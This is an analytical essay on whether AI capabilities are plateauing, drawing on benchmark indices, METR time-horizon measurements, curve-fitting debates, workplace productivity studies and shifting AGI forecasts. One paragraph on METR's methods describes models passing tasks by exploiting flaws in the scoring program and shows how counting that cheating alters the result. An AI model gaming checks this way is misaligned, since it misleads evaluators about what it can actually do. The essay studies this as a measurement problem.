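Sara Hooker, a member of the AI100 panel, argues in her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025) that the relationship between scale and ability is becoming less predictable, and that a bigger model is no longer reliably better. Small models have overtaken many larger ones on public leaderboards. But comparisons by size are harder to interpret on tests where models already score near the maximum, because a better model has little room to score higher.

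Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, checked this on thousands of models that anyone can download. For each model size and date they estimated an attainable score, which only the best 2% of models exceed. Here are their estimates for models with 13 billion parameters, at the beginning and end of data that run from 2022 to 2026:

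| Test | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (hard competition mathematics) | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro (mostly knowledge) | 15% | 52% |

Small models came close to the maximum score in mathematics, which left larger ones little room to do better, but larger models kept a clear advantage on MMLU-Pro. Hooker's conclusion therefore depends on which tests are used.

The fitted model behind these figures is even less favorable to her, because on both tests the estimated benefit of extra parameters was greater at the end of the period than at the beginning. If the logarithms in the formula are natural ones, doubling the size of a 13-billion-parameter model would raise its attainable score from 94% to about 96% on MATH and from 52% to about 60% on MMLU-Pro. The small gain on MATH would remove some 40% of the remaining errors.

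A small model can also take a lot of computation to train. The smallest Llama 3 model, with 8 billion parameters, took more than twice the training computation of GPT-3, which had 175 billion, because Meta trained it on so much more text. If it beats GPT-3, that is a success for scaling, with the extra computation used for more text instead of more parameters. Zhang and colleagues also sorted models by training computation. On four of the six tests, including MMLU-Pro, the best attainable score for a given amount of computation hardly changed from one period to the next between mid-2024 and March 2025. On mathematics it kept rising. So better methods were producing higher mathematics scores from the same computation, while on tests of knowledge the surest way to a higher score was still to use more computation. These results are for open models, most of them far smaller than the ones OpenAI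 or Anthropic sells.

### How the two main trend lines are made

A benchmark that fills up in fourteen months cannot show a trend over four years. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index gets around this by joining many benchmarks together. Its statistical model gives each language model a single number for ability, θ, and each benchmark a difficulty, b, and a slope, a. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

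On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 should score 27%, and one with an ability of 150 should score 73%. Epoch AI looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. This puts two models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

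Epoch AI's index shows no slowdown. Its units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a ten-point gain means only an improvement of half the distance between those two models. GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is about 10 points a year up to GPT-5 and 16 a year afterward. Epoch AI's own trend line, which uses more models, rises by about 14 points a year from September 2024, with no further acceleration.

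METR measures progress in human working time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the 228 tasks that METR used until the autumn of 2026, nearly all to do with software. METR had several engineers attempt each task, usually about four, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29% of the tasks this gave no usable figure, so METR took an expert's estimate. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. From the results METR estimated the model's probability of success, p, on a task that takes a person t minutes:

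ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Each model has its own values of α and β. The left side is zero when p is one half, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so any exponential growth in the chart comes from the results.

These are some of METR's figures:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
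| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four come from METR (2026), which introduced a larger task suite in January. In March METR found that a change to its statistical method lowered recent values by up to 20%. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 the horizon doubled nearly eight times in 35 months, or about once every four and a half months. METR's earlier paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported a doubling every seven months since 2019.

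### What the horizon leaves out

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis have argued that it is misguided to predict the abilities of future AI from METR's graph. One weakness of the graph is its 50% bar, since few employers would accept a worker who failed half the time. If β is 0.6, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks and 99% of the time on 18-second tasks. The low bar is a good reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of dependable work, but it is a weaker objection to the trend, because the UK's AI Security Institute calculated in May 2026 that METR's 80% horizon was doubling about every 4.2 months, as fast as the 50% horizon.

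The time people need for a task may also be a poor measure of its difficulty outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calls the narrow choice of tasks an important limitation. When METR tried the method on questions about videos, the time people needed hardly predicted whether a model would succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite another team that found the same weak correlation across a broad range of paid work. A horizon of several hours in programming therefore does not show whether a model can do several hours of an accountant's or a nurse's work.

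The scale is uneven even within software. METR assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with little improvement, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a factor of ten, took much more. For some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the new estimates fall outside METR's margins of error.

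This mainly affects how to read the results from 2023 and 2024, when the leading models crossed the flat stretch. It doesn't support the idea that progress faded later, because the later doublings were harder. Nguyen and Fithian also scored each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and the resulting curve was almost identical to METR's original one. The chart therefore seems to be a good record of ability on these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. But Nguyen and Fithian warn that longer tasks might contain another unusually flat or steep stretch. On a steep one, the horizon would appear to hit a wall even though the models were improving at the same pace as before.

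The shortage of long tasks caused trouble sooner. The old suite stopped at about 30 hours, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, its horizon depends on a few results, which is why the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide. Repeating a task helps less than it would if attempts were independent, because the results usually agree. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model passed every attempt at a task or failed every one in 83% of cases, compared with the about 60% that METR's curve implies for independent attempts.

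How METR counts cheating can also affect the result. A model may pass a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. Suppose that in eight attempts at eight-hour tasks, a model succeeds honestly three times, cheats twice and fails three times. Its success rate is 37.5% if METR counts the cheating as failure, 62.5% if it counts it as success and 50% if it discards those attempts. With the slope of 0.6 used above, the horizon would be about 4.5, 14 or 8 hours, respectively. For a single model, the choice can change the result by as much as half a year of progress would.

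METR answered some of these complaints on November 20, 2026, with new evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These are single tests of judgment, so they can't show whether this weakness is shrinking.

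### Faster growth or an S-curve

A curve that fits old data closely may still predict badly, because a flexible enough formula can fit almost anything. Epoch AI's April 2026 study therefore judged curves by how well they predicted results that had not been used to fit them. It used four measures of ability: the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index Epoch built from several mathematics tests, and another it built from WeirdML's machine-learning problems.

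Epoch AI fitted eight formulas to each measure. One was a straight line, meaning constant progress. Two others were a line with at most one bend and a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and the rest. The other five curve upward, the most extreme being a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. Epoch AI fitted each formula to only the early data, scored its predictions for the following six months, then added the next observation and repeated the process. Its conclusions held under four ways of choosing the data, such as keeping only record-breaking models or only the main releases of three companies.

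The pair of separate lines fit best overall. The evidence for acceleration was strong on every measure except WeirdML, where a single straight line fit best. On the other three measures, reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several upward-curving formulas fit individual measures nearly as well as the pair of lines, so Epoch AI could not determine a rate of growth. The cause of the change is also unclear, because reasoning models, more reinforcement learning and longer inference all arrived within a few months of each other.

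The study could show that progress had sped up, but it was poorly suited to detecting a ceiling, because none of its eight formulas is an S-curve and only the ones made of line segments could bend downward. It also used few observations, and some formulas started with only four or five. Still, if progress had been fading by early 2026, the upward curves should have predicted scores that were too high, and the straight line should have been more accurate. This happened only on WeirdML.

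METR's report on Anthropic that November suggested a further speed-up, estimating that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. On the benchmark index that Anthropic uses, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Part of this estimate rests on unreleased models. The company's earlier estimate, without the newest of them, was 1.7. thezvi concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. METR noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful from the published report, so outsiders must largely take METR's word.

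The best-known case for an S-curve came from the Wharton School in February 2026. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted this curve:

horizon = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁ × date + δ₂)))

Here γ is the ceiling. The curve rises fastest on June 6, 2025, so on this curve progress was already slowing. It typically missed the measured horizons by about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues wanted to show that the same data supported a plateau about as well as endless doubling. They did not claim to have proved a plateau.

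Ge and colleagues compared errors in a way that favored their S-curve, as they partly admit. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the minutes, so mistaking 4 minutes for 8 counts as much as mistaking 80 for 160. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the minutes themselves, then measured the errors of both in minutes. Their curve also has three adjustable numbers, while METR's has two, and they tested it on the data they had used to fit it.

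Later models are a fairer test of the Wharton paper's forecast. Its S-curve grows fastest around the release of o3 in April 2025, and a curve of this kind is halfway to its ceiling at that point. METR had put o3's horizon at about 110 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly three to four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 passed that at 5.3 hours, a figure METR had published eleven days before the date on the Wharton paper. Some of the overshoot came from METR's new task suite, which raised GPT-5's horizon from about 2.3 hours to 3.6. Raising the ceiling in the same proportion puts it at five or six hours, but Opus 4.6 reached about twice that and Mythos Preview went higher. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander ranks the paper first in a mock hall of fame for people who predicted too early that a curve would level off.

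The same paper contains a second model, which those results do not refute. It multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for its reasoning. In this model, the basic part grew fastest in November 2024, when many people were talking about a wall, and the reasoning part would grow fastest in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's seven-month doubling until July 2026 and then levels off. Each part can at most double after its point of fastest growth, so fewer than two doublings remained after June 2026. Doubling every seven months from o3's 110 minutes gives about seven hours by then, which puts the ceiling somewhere below 30 hours. METR's old suite could not have tested that ceiling because it had no tasks longer than that. Newsroom America reports continued exponential growth on the November suite, which counts against the second model, at least for tasks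 that a program can check.

Ge and colleagues also prove that multiplying several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints produces growth that is exponential at first, slows as each curve passes its midpoint, and finally stops. Growth can therefore look steady even after some of the components have stopped improving, but it continues only if people keep inventing new ones, as they did with reasoning. A curve fitted to past scores can't show whether there will be another such invention.

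### How long an unexplained trend should last

In his May 2026 essay, Alexander agrees that every exponential ends and that the best forecast comes from understanding what drives it. Without that understanding, he says, one should expect a trend to last about as long again as it already has, a rule of thumb known as Lindy's Law. He says United Nations demographers ignored this rule when they kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, as did energy forecasters who kept predicting the same for solar power's growth.

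If we are observing the trend at a random point in its life, and it is T years old, the chance that it lasts at least another t years is T/(T + t). Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, so T is 7. The trend therefore has a 7/9 chance, or about 78%, of lasting two more years and about a 22% chance of ending sooner. It has an even chance of lasting seven more years.

A trend's past survival is a weak test of this rule. The rule would have put the chance of the trend ending within two years at about 40% in March 2022, when Marcus published his essay, and at about 26% during the reports of November 2024. The trend survived both times, as the rule made likely, but survival would also have been likely if the true risk had been 5%. Alexander's hall of fame is no better as evidence, since he picked cases in which people predicted a trend's end too early. Processor clock speeds rose for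 decades and then stalled around 2005, and anyone applying the rule in 2004 would have expected decades more growth.

The 22% figure also depends on a choice of distribution that Alexander himself seems unsure about. He assumes a Pareto distribution, in which a trend that has lasted T years has a (T/(T + t))^k chance of lasting another t. His figure requires k = 1, which makes the median remaining life seven years, as his rule states, but the mean infinite, because a few trends last almost forever. With k = 2, the mean would be seven years, the median only 2.9, and the chance of an end within two years 40%. That would not fit his rule, which is about the median, but he gives no evidence that progress in AI follows k = 1 rather than k = 2.

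He says less about which date to count from. He writes that the forecast for when a trend will change shape should be "the amount of time since the last change." Epoch AI dates a change to the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, about 20 months before he wrote. Counting from then, the rule gives about a 55% chance of another change within two years. That change could be a plateau or another acceleration like the last one. The rule gives little guidance when people can reasonably disagree about which trend to apply it to.

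Alexander's strongest point is about the burden of proof. Someone who says that AI must level off soon because all exponentials do has given no reason for "soon," and 22% is a fair reply to anyone who treats it as nearly certain. The rule is much weaker against someone who has information about the causes. Under his assumptions, the risk that the trend ends falls from about 14% a year when it is seven years old to 9% when it is eleven, because each year it lasts is a reason to expect it to continue longer. The supply of chips, power and text suggests that the risk from shortages will instead rise, from little at first to much more around 2030, when training runs could no longer grow fourfold a year.

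## What users, employers and economic data show

On Epoch AI's index, the best models have improved faster since late 2024 than before. Many people who used them every week over the same period noticed little change, and most executives reported no productivity gain at their firms. Several factors, some of them simple arithmetic, can keep improvement on tests from reaching users and employers.

### Why users can miss an improvement

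People whose questions were already easy for earlier models have little to gain from better ones. Epoch AI's formula for expected scores illustrates this. If the slope is 0.1, GPT-4, with an ability of 125.8, would have a 99% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 80. GPT-6 Astra, with an ability of 167, would have a 99.98% chance. Someone who asks ten such questions a week would go from one wrong answer every ten weeks to one in more than ten years, and might not notice the difference. People who ask questions of difficulty 150 would be more likely to notice, because the success rate would rise from 8% to 85%.

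Developers also release improvements in small steps. Epoch AI's trend is about 14 points a year. If a company released six models a year, each would add a little over two points, enough to raise the success rate on a borderline task from 50% to 56%. A user would have to try the task more than a thousand times with each model to detect the difference reliably. After two years the success rate would be 94%, but few people go back to a two-year-old model to compare.

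Many users never choose the strongest model. Altman wrote on X in August 2025 that before GPT-5, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of Plus subscribers had been using a reasoning model on a given day. Those shares rose to 7% and 24% once GPT-5's software began choosing the model for users. Most free users had therefore missed reasoning models, the largest improvement of the previous year, until GPT-5 came out.

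Most of the default models in one study scored about the same, which could suggest that they have converged, but two scored much higher. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 volunteers put 62 questions to ten systems through their ordinary web pages. Without seeing the system's name, the volunteers then compared each answer with one written by experts and scored the match from 1 (completely unfaithful) to 5. Eight systems averaged between 1.8 and 1.9, and chance could explain the differences between them. Claude and Gemini averaged 3.1 and 3.0.

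Aledhari and colleagues mention diminishing returns as one possible reason for the cluster of eight, along with similar training methods and the limits of their own measure. The last seems the most likely. Random scoring would have averaged 3, so a score of 1.8 for ChatGPT, even on mathematics, suggests that raters were penalizing answers for differing from the single reference, and a correct answer with another structure or emphasis could score badly. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot also ran the same model, GPT-5.2, so the eight systems contained only seven models. The raters had collected the answers themselves and may have recognized some when scoring. Even a perfect version of this study could not detect a plateau, because it compared the systems at only one point in time, and models that are equally good in January can all be much better by December.

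### More code, few more products

Users can also misjudge how much a model helps them, so an impression that AI has changed everything, or nothing, is weak evidence. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers, who listed 246 tasks from projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. Those tasks took 19% longer than the others, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%.

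AI may no longer slow developers down. In a second trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) followed 57 developers through more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had taken part in the first trial, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from 15% less time to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and the returning developers' interval overlaps slightly with the one from the first trial.

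METR distrusts these figures, mainly because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, probably the ones where it helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to record their time. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, but cannot say by how much. The developers' reluctance suggests that they valued the newer tools, although the first trial showed that developers can value a tool that slows them down.

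Company records avoid some of these problems, since nobody has to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output, measured by merged pull requests, within a year. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check before it is added to the product. The records covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

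| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that any human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer commented | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI program reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month, but AI did not necessarily cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after first using AI, and removed company-wide trends by comparing them with developers whose AI use had not changed in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Output rose only about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came with accumulated use. People may need months to learn the tools, or productive people may use them more. Two stricter methods put the average gain from adoption at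 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, so the developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces, and the share of work they later reversed did not rise. But pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. Reviewers mostly coped by approving more of them without comment. Gains were 44% in code begun since 2022 but only 12% in older code, where the effect could be chance. A company with twenty-year-old software should expect smaller gains than this one, which also gave its staff unlimited AI use.

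The study cannot show whether newer models helped more than older ones. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were released during the study period, but the records did not show who used which model, and use of AI was rising steeply anyway. When He and colleagues tested a fake release date in August 2025, a month without a launch, they found an effect as large as those for the real dates.

Code review has become a problem elsewhere too. Developers interviewed and surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) described more and larger pull requests, some from colleagues who had not been careful enough with what AI wrote for them. Many found AI reviewers useful, but those who used them reported no less difficulty keeping up.

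Checking is only one of the steps between writing code and selling a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with one who was equally active in the same week a year earlier, before the tools had spread so widely. People who used autocomplete and two kinds of coding agent made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. It is fairer to compare the rise in releases with the 140% rise in commits from autocomplete and the simpler agents, because the most independent agents cannot publish releases themselves (Eastwood, *AI boosts worker productivity*).

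Demirer's group explains the shrinking gains by how poorly extra code substitutes for human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that no amount of one could make up for a shortage of the other. For a single stage of production, with equal weights chosen here for illustration, this gives

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If human effort stays constant and the amount of code rises to 2.8 times its starting level, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited code would raise output by only 26%. Further improvements in the model would then barely show in finished products until the model also took over some of the human work, such as testing or deciding what to build.

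New apps have multiplied since mid-2025 in Apple's store and Google's Chrome store, with smaller changes in two other marketplaces. But judging by downloads or ratings, Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may have no time for more apps. Neither explanation would be strong evidence about what the models can do. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

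*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) gives a much smaller estimate. It is the data page of a study that used a trained classifier to detect AI-written Python in 30 million commits. The study estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this raised online code contributions by only 3.6%. It measured the effect of AI's spread among 160,000 programmers, while Demirer's group measured people who had adopted particular tools, so the two results conflict less than they appear to.

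### Adoption and profit

Programmers took up AI early, and the rest of the economy has been slower. In September 2025, the investment company Apollo made a chart in which AI use at large companies seemed to be falling, using a US Census Bureau survey sent to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. The programmer Simon Willison redrew the chart a year later. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by October 2026, as were 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. Use had risen steadily since February in every size group. The old figure for the largest firms was about 13%, but much of the jump comes from a change in November 2025, when the bureau began asking about AI in any business function instead of only in producing goods or services.

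Other surveys find far higher use because they cover different firms and use a different question. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of their firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of an hour and a half a week. Nine in ten said AI had changed neither productivity nor employment at their firm in the past three years. Goldman Sachs found 86% adoption among 2,473 small-business owners who had attended its training program, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Of those using AI, 93% reported a positive effect, but only 18% had fully integrated it into their main operations. An owner who saves an hour on a marketing email can truthfully report a benefit that would never appear in the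 firm's accounts.

*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that among firms with over $1 billion in revenue, the share expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit did not rise.

One reason is that companies rarely let the models do what they can. In a PYMNTS survey cited in the outlet's *Apollo Says AI Has Shown 'Zero' Payoff Outside Tech* (2026), 89% of executives had agents somewhere in the business, but 78% would let agents read company systems without acting on them, and only 2% would let them do routine work on their own. A model that completes a 12-hour task half the time is of little use to a firm that forbids it to act. Firms have reason to be cautious. Banks, for example, fear having to pay when an agent buys something a customer did not want, according to *AI's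 anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026). Executives also told Peck that whole workflows might need redesigning. Consultants who agree have a motive to say so, because they sell redesign services. Anthropic does not have that motive, and its filing to go public lists "natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to growth.

In October 2026 Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, claimed that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". According to his figures, reported by Inc. Russia, inflation-adjusted annual revenue per worker at the seven largest American technology companies rose from about $570,000 in early 2023 to $780,000 in the third quarter of 2026. At the other 493 companies in the S&P 500, it stayed between $500,000 and $530,000, and profit margins remained at 9% to 10%.

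These averages are too coarse to support "zero". If AI had raised revenue per worker by 5% at every one of the 493 companies, the average would have risen by about $26,000, which is less than the range over which it varied anyway. If only a tenth of them had gained 5%, the average would have risen by about $2,600. Spending is very uneven. Among the business customers of the payments company Ramp, a tenth of firms make 95.6% of the payments to OpenAI and Anthropic. Exame's *IA ainda não mostra ganhos claros fora das gigantes, diz consultoria* (2026) adds that the 493 include technology companies. Slok also says that firms outside technology are cutting back, but lower spending can come from lower prices. In a sample of Ramp's customers, the number of tokens processed rose faster than spending between mid-September and mid-October.

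National statistics are coarser still. American output per hour grew an average of 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5% from 2005 to 2022. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), attributes the pickup mostly to causes that predate generative AI and judges AI's effect small so far. Small effects are hard to detect in these data. The executives in Yotzov's survey expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years. That is about half a point a year, which is less than productivity growth ordinarily varies from one quarter to the next.

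### Revenue, audited and not

AI companies' revenue has grown much faster than their customers' profits. In August 2026 Reuters reported, citing one source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at over $65 billion a year. In September Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion. These are unaudited run rates, usually calculated by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve rather than adding up a full year's revenue.

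Part of Apollo's data comes from listed companies. Auditors check these companies' annual accounts but normally give their quarterly results only a lighter review. Anthropic's filing to go public must include audited annual accounts, although American rules generally allow unaudited figures for part of a year. Nobody audits what executives tell McKinsey or Goldman Sachs about the benefits of AI.

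Even audited revenue would show only that customers are paying for AI, and they may be doing so before they profit from it. Inc. Russia reports that 80.4% of the top 1% of AI spenders in Ramp's data are backed by venture capital, compared with 13.1% of firms with median spending. Some of the model developers' revenue therefore comes from investors' money, which could stop even if the models kept improving. But heavy users may also be finding real value. At the company He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per programmer in nine months, but that was still only about $19 per pull request.

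### Flat, hard to use, or late

Profits may be flat because the models have stopped improving, because they are improving in ways that firms cannot use, or because the benefits are delayed. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving similar teams either last year's model or the newest one, without telling them which, and counting finished products as well as code.

| Explanation | Newest model, existing workflow | Newest model, after a year or two of practice and reorganization |
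|---|---|---|
| Capability is flat | No more code or products than with the old model | Still no advantage over the old model |
| Capability grows but is hard to use | More code, few more products | More code, few more products |
| Benefits arrive late | More code, few more products | More code and more products |

Nobody has run this experiment, but the first explanation fits the existing evidence poorly. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects with each generation of tools, and the effects followed the timing of major model launches. Better software around the models could account for some of that, but the gains in test scores are also evidence against the first explanation.

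The other two explanations, a delay and a lasting obstacle, predict the same results today. Gains at He and colleagues' company grew over nine months, which favors a delay, as does the history of electricity, which took decades to transform factories. The missing app users favor a lasting obstacle. Companies could help distinguish the two by recording which model each employee uses and following the work through to sales, and researchers could compare firms that reorganized early with similar ones that waited.

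A prediction that gains will be delayed can be tested only if it says how long the delay will last. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey, for example, predicted gains within three years. If a repeat of the survey in early 2029 still finds nine in ten reporting no effect, after years of better models and wider use, the case for a lasting obstacle will be much stronger than it is now.

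## How belief in a wall moves dated forecasts

The date in an AGI forecast depends on how likely the forecaster thinks a plateau is. A modest change in that probability can move the date by years, even if the forecaster's expectations for the next two years hardly change.

### An illustration with invented numbers

METR's lower bound for the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview is 16 hours. Starting from there, the horizon would have to double about 3.4 times for a successor to reach a working month of 167 hours. That would take about 14 months at one doubling every four months, and about 24 months at one every seven. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 30% longer than the one before, it would take about 19 months. If growth levels off at 100 hours, the horizon never reaches 167 hours and the forecaster has no date to give, even though the record up to 16 hours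 could look the same.

Since nobody knows whether there is such a ceiling, a forecaster has to mix the cases. Suppose that, if she rules out a plateau, she gives AGI a 19% chance of arriving within two years, 50% within four and 81% within eight. (The logarithm of the wait then follows a bell curve.) Now she admits some chance of a permanent plateau, which would mean that AGI never arrives. All her other figures shrink in proportion:

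| Chance of a permanent plateau | AGI within 2 years | Within 4 years | Within 8 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19% | 50% | 81% | 4.0 years |
| 10% | 17% | 45% | 73% | 4.5 years |
| 20% | 15% | 40% | 65% | 5.2 years |
| 30% | 14% | 35% | 56% | 6.3 years |
| 40% | 12% | 30% | 48% | 8.7 years |
| 50% | 10% | 25% | 40% | none |

A forecaster's median is the date by which she thinks the chance of AGI reaches 50%. If she gives a plateau a 30% chance, only 70% of the probability is left for futures in which AGI arrives, so her median moves to the 71st percentile (50/70) of her plateau-free forecast. Once she gives a plateau a 50% chance, her total probability of AGI never exceeds one half and she has no median date. Yet if her plateau-free median was four years away, she still gives AGI a one-in-four chance within four years. Two people whose medians are several years apart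 may nearly agree about the next two years.

The mode, the single most likely moment, stays 2.1 years away in every row of this example. A reporter who compares last year's mode with this year's median will therefore find a delay even if the forecaster has not changed her mind.

News changes how likely a plateau seems. Bayes' rule updates the odds of a belief by multiplying them by how many times likelier the news is if the belief is true than if it is false. A 20% chance of a plateau is odds of 1 to 4. A disappointing release that is twice as likely under a plateau changes the odds to 2 to 4, or 33%. A record-breaking release that is six times as likely without a plateau then lowers them to 1 to 12, or about 8%. Ignoring the time between releases, the median wait in the example rises from 5.2 years to 6.9, then falls to 4.3.

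Readers can easily overdo this by counting the same news more than once. Treating the three articles of November 2024 as independent, each doubling the odds, would have raised a reader's belief in a wall from 20% to 67% and left the forecast with no median date. If the same few employees had talked to all three outlets, the right figure was closer to 33%.

### What the *AI 2027* authors changed, and why

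The best-documented series of dates comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028, which is why the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027* has the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

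The group uses "AGI" to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI, its term for a system that matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the medians of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland up to January 2026. Both medians then moved a year and a half earlier, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), so the April 2026 dates below are the January dates minus a year and a half.

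| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 | Lifland: early versions of the group's model, and a strong result on a test of AI research |
| February 2025 | 2028 | | Gap between benchmarks and real work |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Lifland: the model published with the scenario |
| July and August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a conversation with another forecaster. Lifland: corrections to the model, and "downlift" |
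| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario, and first results of a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | Faster growth of time horizons |

Over 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median date later by about three and a half years. He connected only the first year of that shift with trouble in pre-training, and only loosely. His main reason in February was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about how large the gap still is between scoring well on benchmarks and doing real work. He added that he probably found it convincing because his intuitions had been "shaped by events like the pretraining slowdown".

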